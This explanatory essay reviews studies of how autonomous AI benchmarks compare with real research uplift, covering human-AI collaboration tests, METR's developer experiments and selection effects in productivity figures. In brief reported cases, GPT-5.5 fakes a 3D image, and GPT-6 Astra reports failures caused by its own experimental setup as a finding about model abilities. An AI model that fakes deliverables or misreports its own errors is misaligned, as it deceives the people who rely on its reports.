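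A repeat of the experiment with newer models could come out differently, since Kinniment and colleagues found in November that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too. Still, two of the strongest models of mid-2026 could, between them, do all the engineering for a research project without producing a publishable result, and a benchmark of engineering tasks would not have detected that failure.

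The lack of human feedback matters more here than in the coding study. A supervisor who checked in after five hours could have told the agent to keep exploring, and one who read the AI reviews could have pointed out which criticism was fatal. Nobody has tested how much that would have helped. The experiment is evidence against giving an agent a whole research question and leaving it alone for six days. It is much weaker evidence against having a researcher choose the experiments and an agent run them, because the agents ran experiments well.

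How much this matters for the leading laboratories depends on what their researchers work on. If most AI progress comes from improving well-defined metrics, benchmarks of that kind of work are more representative than they look. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research.

Agents can also fall short on a task with a clear score if it calls for a new idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The technique in the paper has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' success was easy to express as a number, and they spent thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time on experiments, but their best attempts achieved only 15% of the improvement in the paper.

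### Epoch AI tries to automate its own staff

In October, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested six models on 11 tasks its own employees do, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch listed requirements for each task and judged the results by the standards it sets for its staff. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could leave the task to the AI.

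The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because the requirements they met may have been the easier ones. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could carry out.

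*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on newer models. Again, none of the six reached the standard for an employee on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two are roughly level on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, which combines the results of many benchmarks, so a research manager using that index to choose between them would have had no reason to expect a 17-point gap on Epoch's own work.

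On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempt and have trouble picking out the key findings, much like the agents in the shadow evaluations. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a problem for anyone hoping to make such tests cheaper with AI grading. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives an example from freelance work, where GPT-5.5 faked a 3D image. A judge has to open the project and inspect the geometry to catch the fake, and an AI that can't reliably operate the software won't do that.

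Epoch's test included the strongest public models of the time, so the objection about older models doesn't apply to it, but two others do. First, its standards are those of one small organisation with its own house style. Second, Epoch removes tasks that models can do, which makes the test harder as models improve and partly explains why no model passed any task. For example, it dropped a basic chart-making task when Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart at the first attempt most of the time.

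An output that falls short can still save time. If every requirement took equal work, an output that met 82% of them would leave the researcher 18% of the work. Adding 45 minutes for instructions and checking, a four-hour task would take the researcher about an hour and a half, a speedup of 2.7, even though the agent never passes. If the missing requirements made up half of the work, the speedup would be 1.45.

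These figures assume that the person checking finds every mistake. In one of Epoch's October tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output length limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who read only the report might have believed it, and finding the mistake required looking at how the agent had set up the experiment.

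## What useful abilities do autonomous evaluations miss?

Autonomous scores can also understate an agent's usefulness. They cover only the agent's final submission, but a researcher still working on the task can use many things that the submission leaves out, such as a partial analysis or a warning that the plan won't work.

*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025) found a large gap of this kind in coding. The researchers kept a task template only if the models they tested almost always failed it. AI working alone passed 0.67% of the tasks, and 45 expert developers working alone passed 18.89%. With AI, the developers passed 31.11%. Models that scored close to zero on their own therefore raised people's pass rate by 12 percentage points. The size of this gain says little about how much AI would help with other work, because the researchers designed the tasks to be too hard for AI alone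 and tedious to do by hand.

### Help that never reaches the final answer

Suppose Ines asks an agent to reproduce a result from a paper. The agent prepares the data and trains the model correctly but makes a mistake in the evaluation code, so the accuracy it reports is meaningless. Ines fixes the code in an hour, and the agent has still saved her most of a day. A benchmark that compares the reported accuracy with the paper's would count this as a failure. Some benchmarks give points for completed steps, but a step that earns half the points may involve only a tenth of the work.

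An agent can also save time by finding and explaining relevant papers. Ines plans a week of experiments on the order in which a model sees its training data. The agent finds a paper that already ran them and explains why the paper's measure of difficulty would also suit her data. She cancels the experiments, so there is no result to grade. In an autonomous evaluation, the agent would have to run them anyway, and the literature search would count only if it improved the final score.

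Criticising a plan takes less skill than making a good one. An agent might notice that Ines's comparison of two training methods gives one twice as many steps, even if it couldn't design a better comparison itself. An agent working alone has only its own plan to criticise, and it may not know which criticisms matter, as happened in the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues.

Autonomous evaluations can also miss an agent's ability to find bugs. If a model has been training slightly worse since last week, Ines may need a day to find the faulty line and five minutes to fix it. An agent that finds the line but writes a broken fix has done nearly all of the work, but coding benchmarks usually score it as a failure because they run tests on the fix.

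Asking a question is sometimes the most useful thing an agent can do. For example, when Ines asks for a chart "without the outliers", the agent asks whether she means runs that crashed or runs with unusually poor results. Nobody would answer this in an autonomous evaluation, where the instructions are supposed to be complete. An agent there gets full marks if it guesses correctly but has nothing to submit if it stops to ask.

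Agents also differ in how well they take correction. Suppose Ines notices ten minutes into a run that the agent is tuning a model on data she wanted to keep for the final test, and she tells it so. An agent that takes correction well switches to other data, redoes whatever the mistake affected and keeps the rest. A worse one starts over, or goes back to the wrong data an hour later. In an autonomous evaluation nobody would correct them, so both would finish with the same invalid result and the same score.

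Finally, an evaluation that scores only accuracy misses an agent's ability to flag answers it is unsure of. Suppose an agent fills in a table of 20 results from old experiment logs and gets two wrong. Checking each entry takes three minutes, so checking the whole table takes an hour. If the agent marks four entries as doubtful and both errors are among them, Ines can find the errors in 12 minutes. The table scores 90% with or without the marks. Ines can only take this shortcut if she has good reason to trust the marks, because an agent that is confidently wrong would lead her to check the wrong entries.

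Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, give a similar list of neglected abilities, including adapting to what a user intends and helping people learn. They argue that current benchmarks mostly reward confident, definitive answers, but they don't measure how much this matters.

Evaluators can test some of these abilities without a person by making each one a separate task. For example, they could give agents flawed research plans and count how many flaws the agents find. Asking questions and responding to corrections are harder to test this way because someone has to supply the answers and corrections.

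### Research projects with less and less guidance

One approach is to vary what a researcher tells the agent at the start. *ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 60 research projects in 11 fields, including physics, biology and computer science, at four levels of guidance, while keeping the data, required outputs and scoring the same.

With full guidance, the instructions set out the whole method. For a project on predicting how a physical system changes, they included the governing equation and the procedure for solving it. At the next level, the instructions named only the kind of equation and numerical method to use. At the third level, the agents got the goal and the data, and they had to work out the rest. The last level added irrelevant information to test whether it would distract them.

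With full guidance, 18 combinations of model and agent software scored an average of 50.91 out of 100. Removing the written procedure lowered the average by nearly 22 points, to 29.10, and also removing the name of the method lowered it by only another 2.5, to 26.62. The distractions made almost no difference.

When agents were given the method's name but not the procedure, they also used 59% more tokens (the pieces of text that models process) than with full guidance. They used 25% more when they had to choose the method themselves. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the name can tie an agent to one approach while leaving it to reconstruct all the details.

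A researcher who already knows how to run an experiment can give a model full guidance. With full guidance, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on its highest reasoning setting both scored about 72. When they had to choose the method themselves, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51.6 and Opus 5 scored 40.7. That 11-point gap might not matter to researchers who can specify the work themselves. Opus 5 had only one run, so its scores are less certain.

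*ASI-Bench* measures how much agents benefit from instructions, which is only part of collaboration, since nobody answers questions or steps in during a run. The scores also leave out the time spent writing a full procedure, and in some projects writing it could be most of the intellectual work.

### Advice before and during a run

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) did involve people. An agent running Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 created benchmarks for other research agents. In each of ten rounds, the agent wrote ten tasks, other agents attempted them, and AI judges checked whether the tasks were valid and useful. The agent then used the results to revise the benchmark. The aim was a benchmark that current models can't easily solve, so lower scores are better, as long as the tasks pass the judges' checks.

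Li and colleagues compared three levels of human feedback given at the start: none, where the agent chose its own subject; coarse, a one-sentence statement of what the benchmark should test; and fine, a detailed specification and a set of sources picked by a person. The table gives scores for the benchmark that the agent made with no feedback and for one on whether an author's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism.

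| Human feedback | Muse Spark 1.1 | Nemotron 3.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 80 | 98.0 |
| Coarse | 84.4 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Fine | 43.5 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

The agent used Muse Spark's attempts to guide its revisions and never saw the other two models' results. Those models' scores also fell, so the agent had not simply found tricks that defeat Muse Spark. As with the named method in *ASI-Bench*, a brief hint helped much less than detailed instructions. Fine feedback made less difference to Opus 5 on a second benchmark, about avoiding research ideas that have already failed, where it scored 84.4 instead of 90.7.

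The comparison with no feedback is weak because it uses a single run, and the agent may have picked an easy subject. The detailed specification and the sources were also provided together, so it is unclear which helped more.

Li and colleagues ran a cleaner test of correction midway through a run. Work on a third benchmark, about bugs that silently make a model train worse, had stalled after five rounds, with Muse Spark still scoring above 92. They split the run into two copies, one of which continued alone while the other received three instructions from a person: make the tasks take hours, build them from complete files instead of excerpts, and grade each fix by how the code behaves. Muse Spark scored 88.1 on the final benchmark made without the advice and 64.2 on the one made with it, while Nemotron scored 83.8 and 48.8.

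The two copies were identical up to the split, so the advice is the most likely cause of the difference, although each was run only once. An autonomous evaluation would have recorded only the first copy and missed how much the agent could do with three sentences of advice. The comparison still doesn't measure uplift, because the scores leave out the time the person spent studying the run and deciding what to say.

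### What professionals do with an agent's output

Outside experiments, people decide for themselves what to keep. In *KOLAB*, Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026) recorded 115 hours of work by 50 professionals from 40 occupations. Each used Claude, and sometimes other AI tools, to work on problems from their own job in two sessions of about an hour each.

Annotators then traced what happened to 692 pieces of AI output. The professionals used 66% of them unchanged, modified 19% and rejected 15%. In legal work they modified 41%. One architect asked Claude for a floor plan, kept its general room arrangement and redrew the walls to fix how people would move through the lobby and storage areas. A grader might well have failed the original plan, even though it was useful to the architect.

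Hayati and colleagues used the recordings to test whether models can predict what a person will do with an output. An agent that predicts a rejection could ask a question first or point out the part most likely to need changes. Predictions were scored by F1, averaged over the three possible responses, where 1 is perfect. Always predicting that the person will use the output unchanged scores 0.27. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.49, and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.51 on about half of the cases. Both did worst at predicting rejections. Giving the models more of the earlier recording didn't reliably improve their predictions.

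The models were also poor at judging how satisfied people were with the collaboration. Always predicting the most common rating gave a smaller average error than any model's predictions.

*KOLAB* doesn't measure how much the agents helped, because nobody did the same work without AI. The professionals also chose their own problems, and an output they used unchanged could still be wrong.

### Simulated researchers

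*PersonaScienceBench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the person with another copy of the model. It adapts 200 tasks from five science benchmarks, including *ASI-Bench*, so that this simulated researcher has information the agent lacks. In the *ASI-Bench* tasks, for example, the agent starts with only the goal, while the simulated researcher knows the method.

For some of the tasks, Wu and colleagues counted how many of the missing facts the agent obtained by asking. Claude Haiku 5.5 recovered 92% of them and GPT-6 Sol 78%, although GPT-6 Sol scored higher on the tasks as a whole (38.5 out of 100, compared with 33.5). The final score alone would hide Haiku's advantage in recovering missing facts. But each model both asked and answered the questions, so a low recovery rate could mean that it asks poor questions or that it answers them poorly.

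### Evaluating people and AI together

Tests of separate abilities still don't measure how much a model helps a researcher overall. A model may ask excellent questions but take so long over them that the researcher would rather work alone. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, argue that evaluators should more often let people and AI solve tasks together and score the joint result. They call these centaur evaluations, after the chess term for a team of a person and a computer.

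The project's web page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, describes what such an evaluation has to specify: who takes part, what the person and the model can see and do, and how to score the result. It summarises the performance of a model with a person as

Y = f(K, L)

where K is the budget for tokens or computing power and L is the minutes of human time. An autonomous score is f(K, 0), and a person without AI achieves f(0, L). The gain from AI is f(K, L) − f(0, L), so the autonomous score doesn't enter into it.

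With enough measurements, one could also find the task speedup at any given score. The lab proposes reporting how much each extra minute of human time adds, so that a researcher could judge whether it is worth staying involved. These are proposals so far, and according to the page, the lab's own evaluations are still in preparation.

Kulveit and colleagues make the same case and add that benchmarks influence what developers build. They argue that if success means beating a person, developers will build AI that replaces people instead of AI that works well with them. This argument is about what kind of AI developers should build, so it would hold even if autonomous scores predicted uplift perfectly.

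### Two abilities in the same person

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, tried to separate how well people solve problems alone from how well they solve them with AI. They analysed 667 people's answers to 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person first answered a few questions alone, then answered others with a randomly assigned AI model, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

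The analysis gives each person two abilities, θ for working alone and κ for working with AI. Each question has a difficulty β, which changes by γ when AI is available. The chances of a correct answer are

alone: 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

with AI: 1 / (1 + e^−(κ − β − γ))

A person has an even chance of answering a question correctly when their ability equals its difficulty. Because different people answered the same questions both alone and with AI, the model can separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions they got.

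People answered 55.5% of the questions correctly on their own. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that Llama raised this by 16 percentage points and GPT-4o by 24. People improved even on questions that the AI couldn't solve alone, so they weren't just copying its answers. In an older set of experiments, people saw the AI's advice but couldn't discuss it with the AI. On every question that the AI got wrong, they did worse than people working alone. Discussion with the AI may explain the different results, although the tasks and the AI systems also differed.

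A model that gave each person two abilities, one for solving problems alone and one for working with AI, predicted held-out answers better than a model with a single ability. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34, or 0.64 among people who had answered six questions alone instead of three. People who are good at solving problems alone therefore tend to do well with AI, but not reliably.

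Riedl and Weidmann also had language models rate people's prompts for signs that the writer was thinking about what the AI knew and needed. People whose prompts were rated higher did better with AI but not clearly better working alone. This is only an association, and a clear prompt may help whether or not its writer was thinking about the AI's perspective.

However, these are abilities of people. Riedl and Weidmann had only two models, and we would need to compare many to learn whether the best autonomous model is also the best partner.

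### Cost, participants and repetition

Evaluating people and AI together can be expensive, but participants' pay need not be the largest cost. Hayati and colleagues paid 50 professionals $100 each, or $5,000 in total, before bonuses for extra time. A single run of *ASI-Bench* cost about $1,550 with GPT-5.6 Sol on its highest setting and $2,728 with Claude Opus 5. Experienced AI researchers would charge far more than $50 an hour, though, and many would be reluctant to give up the time.

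Delay is harder to avoid, because a study with people may take months to organise and analyse, while a laboratory can run an autonomous benchmark on a new model within days. Riedl and Weidmann's paper is from November 2026, but the models it studied, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, date from 2024. By the time a study of human-AI teams appears, researchers may have moved on to other models and other ways of using them.

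The results also depend on who takes part. Riedl and Weidmann themselves found that people with the same solo ability can differ a lot in how well they work with AI. Assigning people to models at random, as in their data, makes the comparison between models fair, but it doesn't show that other people would gain the same amount. Gains on multiple-choice questions are also a poor guide to what an AI researcher would gain on a research project. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring each participant's skill at working with AI and having the same people work under different conditions.

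A more basic difficulty in repeating such a study is that people remember the tasks they have solved, while a model can attempt the same task many times without remembering it. Evaluators need new people or new tasks for each new model, and either change can shift the result.

Simulated people could make the tests cheap and repeatable. Kulveit and colleagues propose using autonomous tests for basic screening, simulated people during development, and real people before deployment. They accept that current simulations probably miss tiredness, bias and much of the variety among real users. The *KOLAB* results are another reason for caution, because a model that can't predict when a professional will reject its work is unlikely to play that professional convincingly.

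In *PersonaScienceBench*, giving the simulated researcher a detailed personality changed the average score by less than 2 points for 13 of the 17 models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The agents may cope well with different researchers, or the simulated researchers may be too much alike. Finding out which would require a comparison with real people.

### Do the two abilities rise together?

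Better autonomous agents are also better partners to some extent, but not always. Across the 18 combinations in *ASI-Bench*, the correlation between scores with full guidance and scores with no method is 0.94. Across the same 17 models in *PersonaScienceBench*, the correlation between the overall score and the share of missing facts recovered is about 0.73, partly because finding the missing facts helps an agent complete the task.

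Both sets of models range from weak to very strong, which makes high correlations easier to get. A researcher usually chooses among a few of the best models, and their order can change, as it did for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Training can also improve how well a model works with a user without improving how well it works alone. Li and colleagues trained two open models on conversations in which a simulated user clarifies or changes a request and points out mistakes. They tested the models on programming problems in the usual version, which states everything at the start, and in a multi-message version. The larger model's score on the multi-message version rose from 37.2% to 50.6%. Its average over both versions rose from 49.1% to 55.7%, so if the two count equally, its score on the usual version stayed at about 61%, and an ordinary benchmark would have shown no progress. The smaller model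 improved on both versions, but much more on the multi-message one.

Even if models that scored higher alone always helped people more, we couldn't tell from autonomous scores how much more. In Riedl and Weidmann's data, GPT-4o was 32 percentage points more accurate than Llama when each worked alone, but only about six points more accurate when people used them. Using the autonomous scores to predict the benefit of switching from Llama to GPT-4o would therefore have overestimated it about fivefold. The gap was smaller partly because people could already answer over half of the questions themselves. If each pair succeeded whenever either partner would have succeeded alone, and their mistakes were unrelated, the gap would be 14 points.

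## What happens to the figures when people choose which tasks to give AI?

The people in Riedl and Weidmann's data could not choose which questions to answer with AI, but people at work can, and they usually use it where they expect it to help. A study of only those tasks overstates how much AI speeds up the job as a whole, and a study that leaves them out understates it. This is a selection effect, a bias that comes from studying tasks or people that differ systematically from the ones of interest.

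### Ten tasks and three averages

Suppose Ines has ten tasks that would each take her two hours without AI. AI makes three of them four times as fast and doesn't speed up the other seven. All ten take 20 hours without AI and 15.5 hours with it (3 × 0.5 + 7 × 2), so her true overall speedup is 20 / 15.5, or 1.29.

An experimenter then offers to pay her to do her tasks with or without AI, depending on a coin flip. Ines doesn't want to get stuck doing the three AI-friendly tasks by hand, so she submits only the other seven, and the experiment finds a speedup of 1.0. Somebody else studies the logs of her AI tool, which cover only the three tasks she gave it, so this study finds a speedup of 4.

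| Tasks in the average | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 20 | 15.5 | 1.29 |
| Tasks given to AI | 6 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Tasks admitted to the experiment | 14 | 14 | 1.0 |

Each average is correct for the tasks it covers, but a laboratory needs the average over all tasks to know how much faster Ines gets through her work. Recruiting more people like her wouldn't bring the experiment's average closer to 1.29, since they would hold back the same kinds of tasks. The coin flip doesn't help either, because it makes the comparison fair only for the tasks people submit. If Ines held back two of the three tasks instead of all three, the experiment's average would be 1.10.

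### METR's second developer experiment

METR ran into this problem when it tried to update its early-2025 trial, in which AI had slowed developers down. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the new experiment, which began in August 2025. Ten of the original 16 developers came back, and METR recruited 47 more from a wider range of open-source projects, including smaller, less mature ones. The 57 developers had a median of ten years' experience and supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories.

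The design was much the same as before, except that METR now paid developers $50 an hour instead of $150.

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval | Task speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, all 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both of the new intervals include zero, so the raw results are compatible with no speedup. METR (2026) thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls the data only very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

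The main problem was that developers had become reluctant to work without AI. A growing share said they wouldn't want to do half of their work without it, even for $50 an hour on tasks they chose, and some refused to take part. Of those who did, 30% to 50% told METR that they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take 20 hours by hand and two with AI. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

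METR puts most of this down to higher expectations of AI, though it says the pay cut probably contributed. Developers who gain the most from AI also lose the most by working without it, so a lower rate is likely to drive them away first. (METR's later fixed-task pilot gave everyone AI and so didn't have to ask anyone to do without it.)

Some developers also dropped tasks after the coin flip. They were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the dropped tasks were the ones that would have taken longest by hand, the remaining tasks make working without AI look faster, and AI less useful, than it was.

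Recording the time had also become harder. Developers often switched to an unrelated task while an agent worked, and some ran several agents at once. Suppose a developer uses agents to work on two issues at the same time and finishes both in two hours. If each issue would have taken two hours by hand and she records two hours for each, her measured speedup is 1.0, although she did four hours' worth of work in two.

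### Is the result a lower bound?

METR argues that the missing developers and tasks are those with the most to gain from AI, so the true speedup for these developers is probably larger than the measured one. The selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but that minority includes the heaviest users of AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes a little further and says the data suggest that recent models cause "material acceleration". That conclusion depends on the argument about missing data, because the intervals alone don't support it.

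The weak point is that developers withheld tasks on which they *expected* a large gain. In the early-2025 trial, developers expected AI to save them a lot of time, but it slowed them down. If developers' expectations were unrelated to the real speedup, withholding those tasks wouldn't bias the result.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), an outside analysis of METR's published data, found some sign that developers' expectations were informative. It estimated a speedup of 6% over the whole sample. The speedup was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast, before the coin flip, that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest.

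This is weak support. TFD tried other ways of splitting the tasks, got odd results from the simplest one, and settled on a one-hour cutoff partly because higher cutoffs tended to produce bigger differences. The post focuses on the estimates rather than their uncertainty, so the gap between 5% and 12% could be noise.

TFD also estimated a separate effect for each developer, using a model that pulls noisy individual results towards the average. The highest was 25%. TFD then made a rough estimate of what selection might have hidden. It assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing from the data, and that AI helped the missing ones about as much as it helped the best cases in the data. This raised the speedup to 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favour a high figure and doesn't offer 20% as a best guess.

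Even so, 20% could be too low, because the withheld tasks may be unlike anything in the sample. The developer who withheld 20-hour issues expected AI to do them ten times as fast. Suppose that expectation was right and AI cut the time for everything else by 6%. The overall speedup would be 1.17 if such tasks made up 10% of a developer's hours without AI, and 1.45 if they made up 30%. METR reported how many developers withheld tasks but not what share of their work those tasks made up, so nobody can correct the estimate.

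METR's averaging method may instead make its estimate too high. As far as TFD can tell, METR compared the logarithms of task times, which amounts to taking the geometric mean of the speedups on individual tasks. If Ines submitted all ten of her tasks, this method would give a speedup of 4^0.3, or 1.52, instead of 1.29. So an experiment that includes every task can still overstate the hours saved if AI helps with some tasks far more than others. METR's result is probably a lower bound, as METR says, but the averaging method makes that less certain.

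### Reports and logs that run high

Surveys and usage logs are more likely to err in the opposite direction, by overstating how much AI helps. People asked about AI's benefits may well think of the impressive cases. In its survey of 349 technical workers, METR looked closely at seven people who had said, on at least two of its questions, that AI made their work ten or more times as valuable. METR could see public results from two of them and was confident that both were overstating the gain. Two more gave accounts that didn't fit what METR staff thought agents could do. Another seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR suspected that the agents had increased the quantity of work more than its value. The remaining two gave too little detail to judge.

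The figures also depend on who answers the survey. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and people who have thought a lot about AI or have unusual views on it may be more willing to finish a long survey about it.

Usage logs don't rely on memory, but they leave out everything people do without AI. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 sessions in which seven of its technical staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts of each session. METR estimated the time people had spent by adding up the ten-minute windows in which they had typed at least one message. Comparing the two estimates gave speedups of about 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person.

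METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on how much more productive its staff became. They are averages over tasks given to AI, like the 4 in Ines's example, and the language model usually estimated longer times than people did. The staff are also specialists, who would have done their own tasks faster than the "experienced engineer" in the estimate. The person with the highest speedup ran more than two main agents at a time on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. This is consistent with METR's experiments missing some of the gain by having developers do one issue at a time, but one person's results can't show that the extra agents caused the higher speedup.

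Estimating the speedup over a whole working day from the logs requires knowing what else people did. METR gives the example of someone who spends half the day with Claude Code at a speedup of 4 and the other half in meetings, for an overall speedup of 2.5. If coding had instead taken half the day before the person started using AI, the overall speedup would be only 1.6. This difference is why Ines's share of coding had to come from a week without AI.

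The same kind of selection can affect estimates for the whole economy. METR (2026) discusses Tamkin and McCrory's estimate that Anthropic's Claude chatbot raises productivity by roughly 17%. They combined the share of work for which people regularly use Claude, about 11%, with an estimate that Claude makes a task five times as fast. METR objects that the fivefold speedup comes from the requests people chose to send. Someone may save that much time on one memo and little or none on the other memos in the same job category.

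### Work that people do only because AI exists

People use AI for some tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have been done without it. Their examples included data dashboards, documentation, tests and exploratory experiments that would not have been worth doing by hand. The respondents used Claude in 59% of their work, so these additional tasks made up about 16% of everything they did.

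Anthropic classed 8.6% of Claude Code tasks as what its staff called fixing papercuts, such as tidying up badly structured code or writing a small tool to speed up another task. People usually put such jobs off, but some of these jobs save time later.

The survey is limited because the answers were not anonymous, the respondents worked for the company that makes Claude, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. The models they used are also more than a year old. In METR's transcript study, one staff member labelled eight code changes and judged that 3.5 of them would not have existed without AI. Those 3.5 changes accounted for about 47% of the time the labelled work would have taken by hand.

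A logged speedup can shrink a lot once we adjust for work that nobody would have done without the agent. Suppose a researcher spends 10 hours with an agent on work that would have taken 40 by hand, a speedup of 4. If 27% of those 40 hours were for tasks nobody would have done otherwise, the agent replaced only about 29 hours of work. The speedup is then 2.9 if the extra tasks are worthless, and between 2.9 and 4 if they have some value.

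In a note on the subject, METR puts bounds on the value of such work. Its example is an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pieces of code, each taking an hour. If AI halves the time for code and the engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, the day's output becomes four documents and eight pieces of code.

- On the *old* tasks, the ones from before AI, eight hours of work now take six. The uplift is 1.33.
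- On the *new* tasks, the ones the engineer actually does now, 12 hours' worth of work takes eight. The uplift is 1.5.

METR argues that the uplift in value lies between these two figures if people choose the most valuable mix of tasks, know how much AI helps with each, and get twice the value from twice as much of everything. With AI, the engineer could produce 1.33 times the old output in the same day. If the engineer chooses a different mix instead, it must be worth at least as much, so value rises by a factor of at least 1.33. Before AI, the engineer could have produced two-thirds of the new output in a day, but preferred the old mix. The new output is therefore worth at most 1.5 times the old. For example, if value is the square root of the product of documents and pieces of code, it rises by a factor of 1.41.

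The gap between the bounds widens as AI improves more at some tasks than at others. If a piece of code took five hours before AI and takes one now, the uplift is 1.67 for the tasks people did before AI and 3 for the tasks they do now, and the same formula for value gives 2.24.

The extreme case is what METR calls a Cadillac task, one that people never did before and do constantly now that it takes little effort. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) show in *Formal Uplift* that the time saved on such tasks can overstate the gain in value by any factor. One of them started building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one at the first attempt. Each app would have taken months by hand, so the time saved looks enormous. But he had hardly built any before, which suggests they weren't worth much compared with the effort. Similarly, Epoch AI calls its estimate of the time engineers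 saved with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, an upper bound because without AI they would have built less, or built it differently.

MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports on a study in which developers using AI wrote much more code, but their releases of new software didn't increase as much. The way people choose which tasks to give AI may partly explain the gap. Testing, review and decisions about what to release could also be slowing releases.

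### Benchmark authors choose too

An autonomous score is an average over tasks that somebody picked. METR notes that benchmarks may cover a narrow range of work that is easy to grade, and agents may do better on that work than on other work. If Ines's three AI-friendly tasks were the only ones with an automatic test, an agent could get full marks on a benchmark made from her work.

Benchmark authors also drop tasks that are easy for models, because a benchmark on which every model succeeds can't be used to compare them. That would remove the same three tasks that Ines withheld and leave the seven on which AI is no help. METR has faced pressure to revise its time horizon suite in this way. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and by early 2026 METR needed much longer ones to keep up with the models. If agents solve a smaller share of tasks after such a revision, that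 doesn't show whether they have become less useful.

Experimenters make a similar choice when they set the tasks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), productivity gains usually range from 20% to 60% in controlled studies and from 15% to 30% in most experiments in real workplaces. The gains in controlled studies could be larger partly because the tasks suit AI better, but real workplaces also differ from controlled studies in many other ways.

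### Why choosing well raises real uplift

A researcher who knows which tasks an agent does well can save more time than expected from its average score. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half of the earlier four-hour tasks and always fails on the others, leaving nothing usable. Instructions and checking take 45 minutes per task. The agent's score is 50% whichever tasks the researcher delegates, but the time saved depends on that choice.

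| Tasks delegated | Average hours per task | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Only those the agent can do | 2.375 | 1.68 |
| All of them | 2.75 | 1.45 |
| A random half | 3.375 | 1.19 |
| Only those it can't do | 4.375 | 0.91 |

On one-hour tasks with the same overhead, delegating everything to this agent would waste time. A researcher who delegated only the tasks it can do would still get a speedup of 1.14. This speedup counts all of the researcher's tasks, so it isn't inflated like the averages above. Researchers can also gain by spending more time on tasks that AI has made faster, which is why the engineer in METR's example gained 41% in value but only 33% on the old mix of work.

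The people Anthropic interviewed delegated work when the result was quick to check (a small v) or a mistake would do little harm (a small L). One didn't delegate tasks that would take less than ten minutes. Another often found it quicker to do a job than to explain everything Claude would need to know about the team's code. Anthropic points out that its staff tended to keep for themselves the kinds of work on which METR's developers had slowed down, and suggests that better choices about what to delegate may explain part of the difference in results.

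Respondents also had reasons other than saving time for giving Claude tasks. On average, they said they wouldn't have enjoyed 44% of the work they did with it. Some reported spending much more time on certain kinds of work when they used Claude, because they had to clean up its code or because they kept working on problems they would once have abandoned.

### When people choose badly

METR's bounds on value assume that people know how much AI helps with each task. People who misjudge this may move their hours to tasks where AI saves little time, and the uplift on their new tasks can then be lower than on their old ones.

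People can misjudge how much time AI saves even on very simple tasks. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered studies with 2,691 participants, using short tasks such as adding two numbers or naming Olympic medallists. One group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot, and another group did them. The predicted saving averaged 55.7 seconds, but the actual saving was 7.5 seconds and not statistically significant. On the easier tasks, using AI took ten seconds longer than working alone.

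Participants judged their own speed well but estimated the time with AI at 43 seconds, when it was 86. Just writing the prompt took an average of 49 seconds, even though 41% of prompts were copied straight from the instructions.

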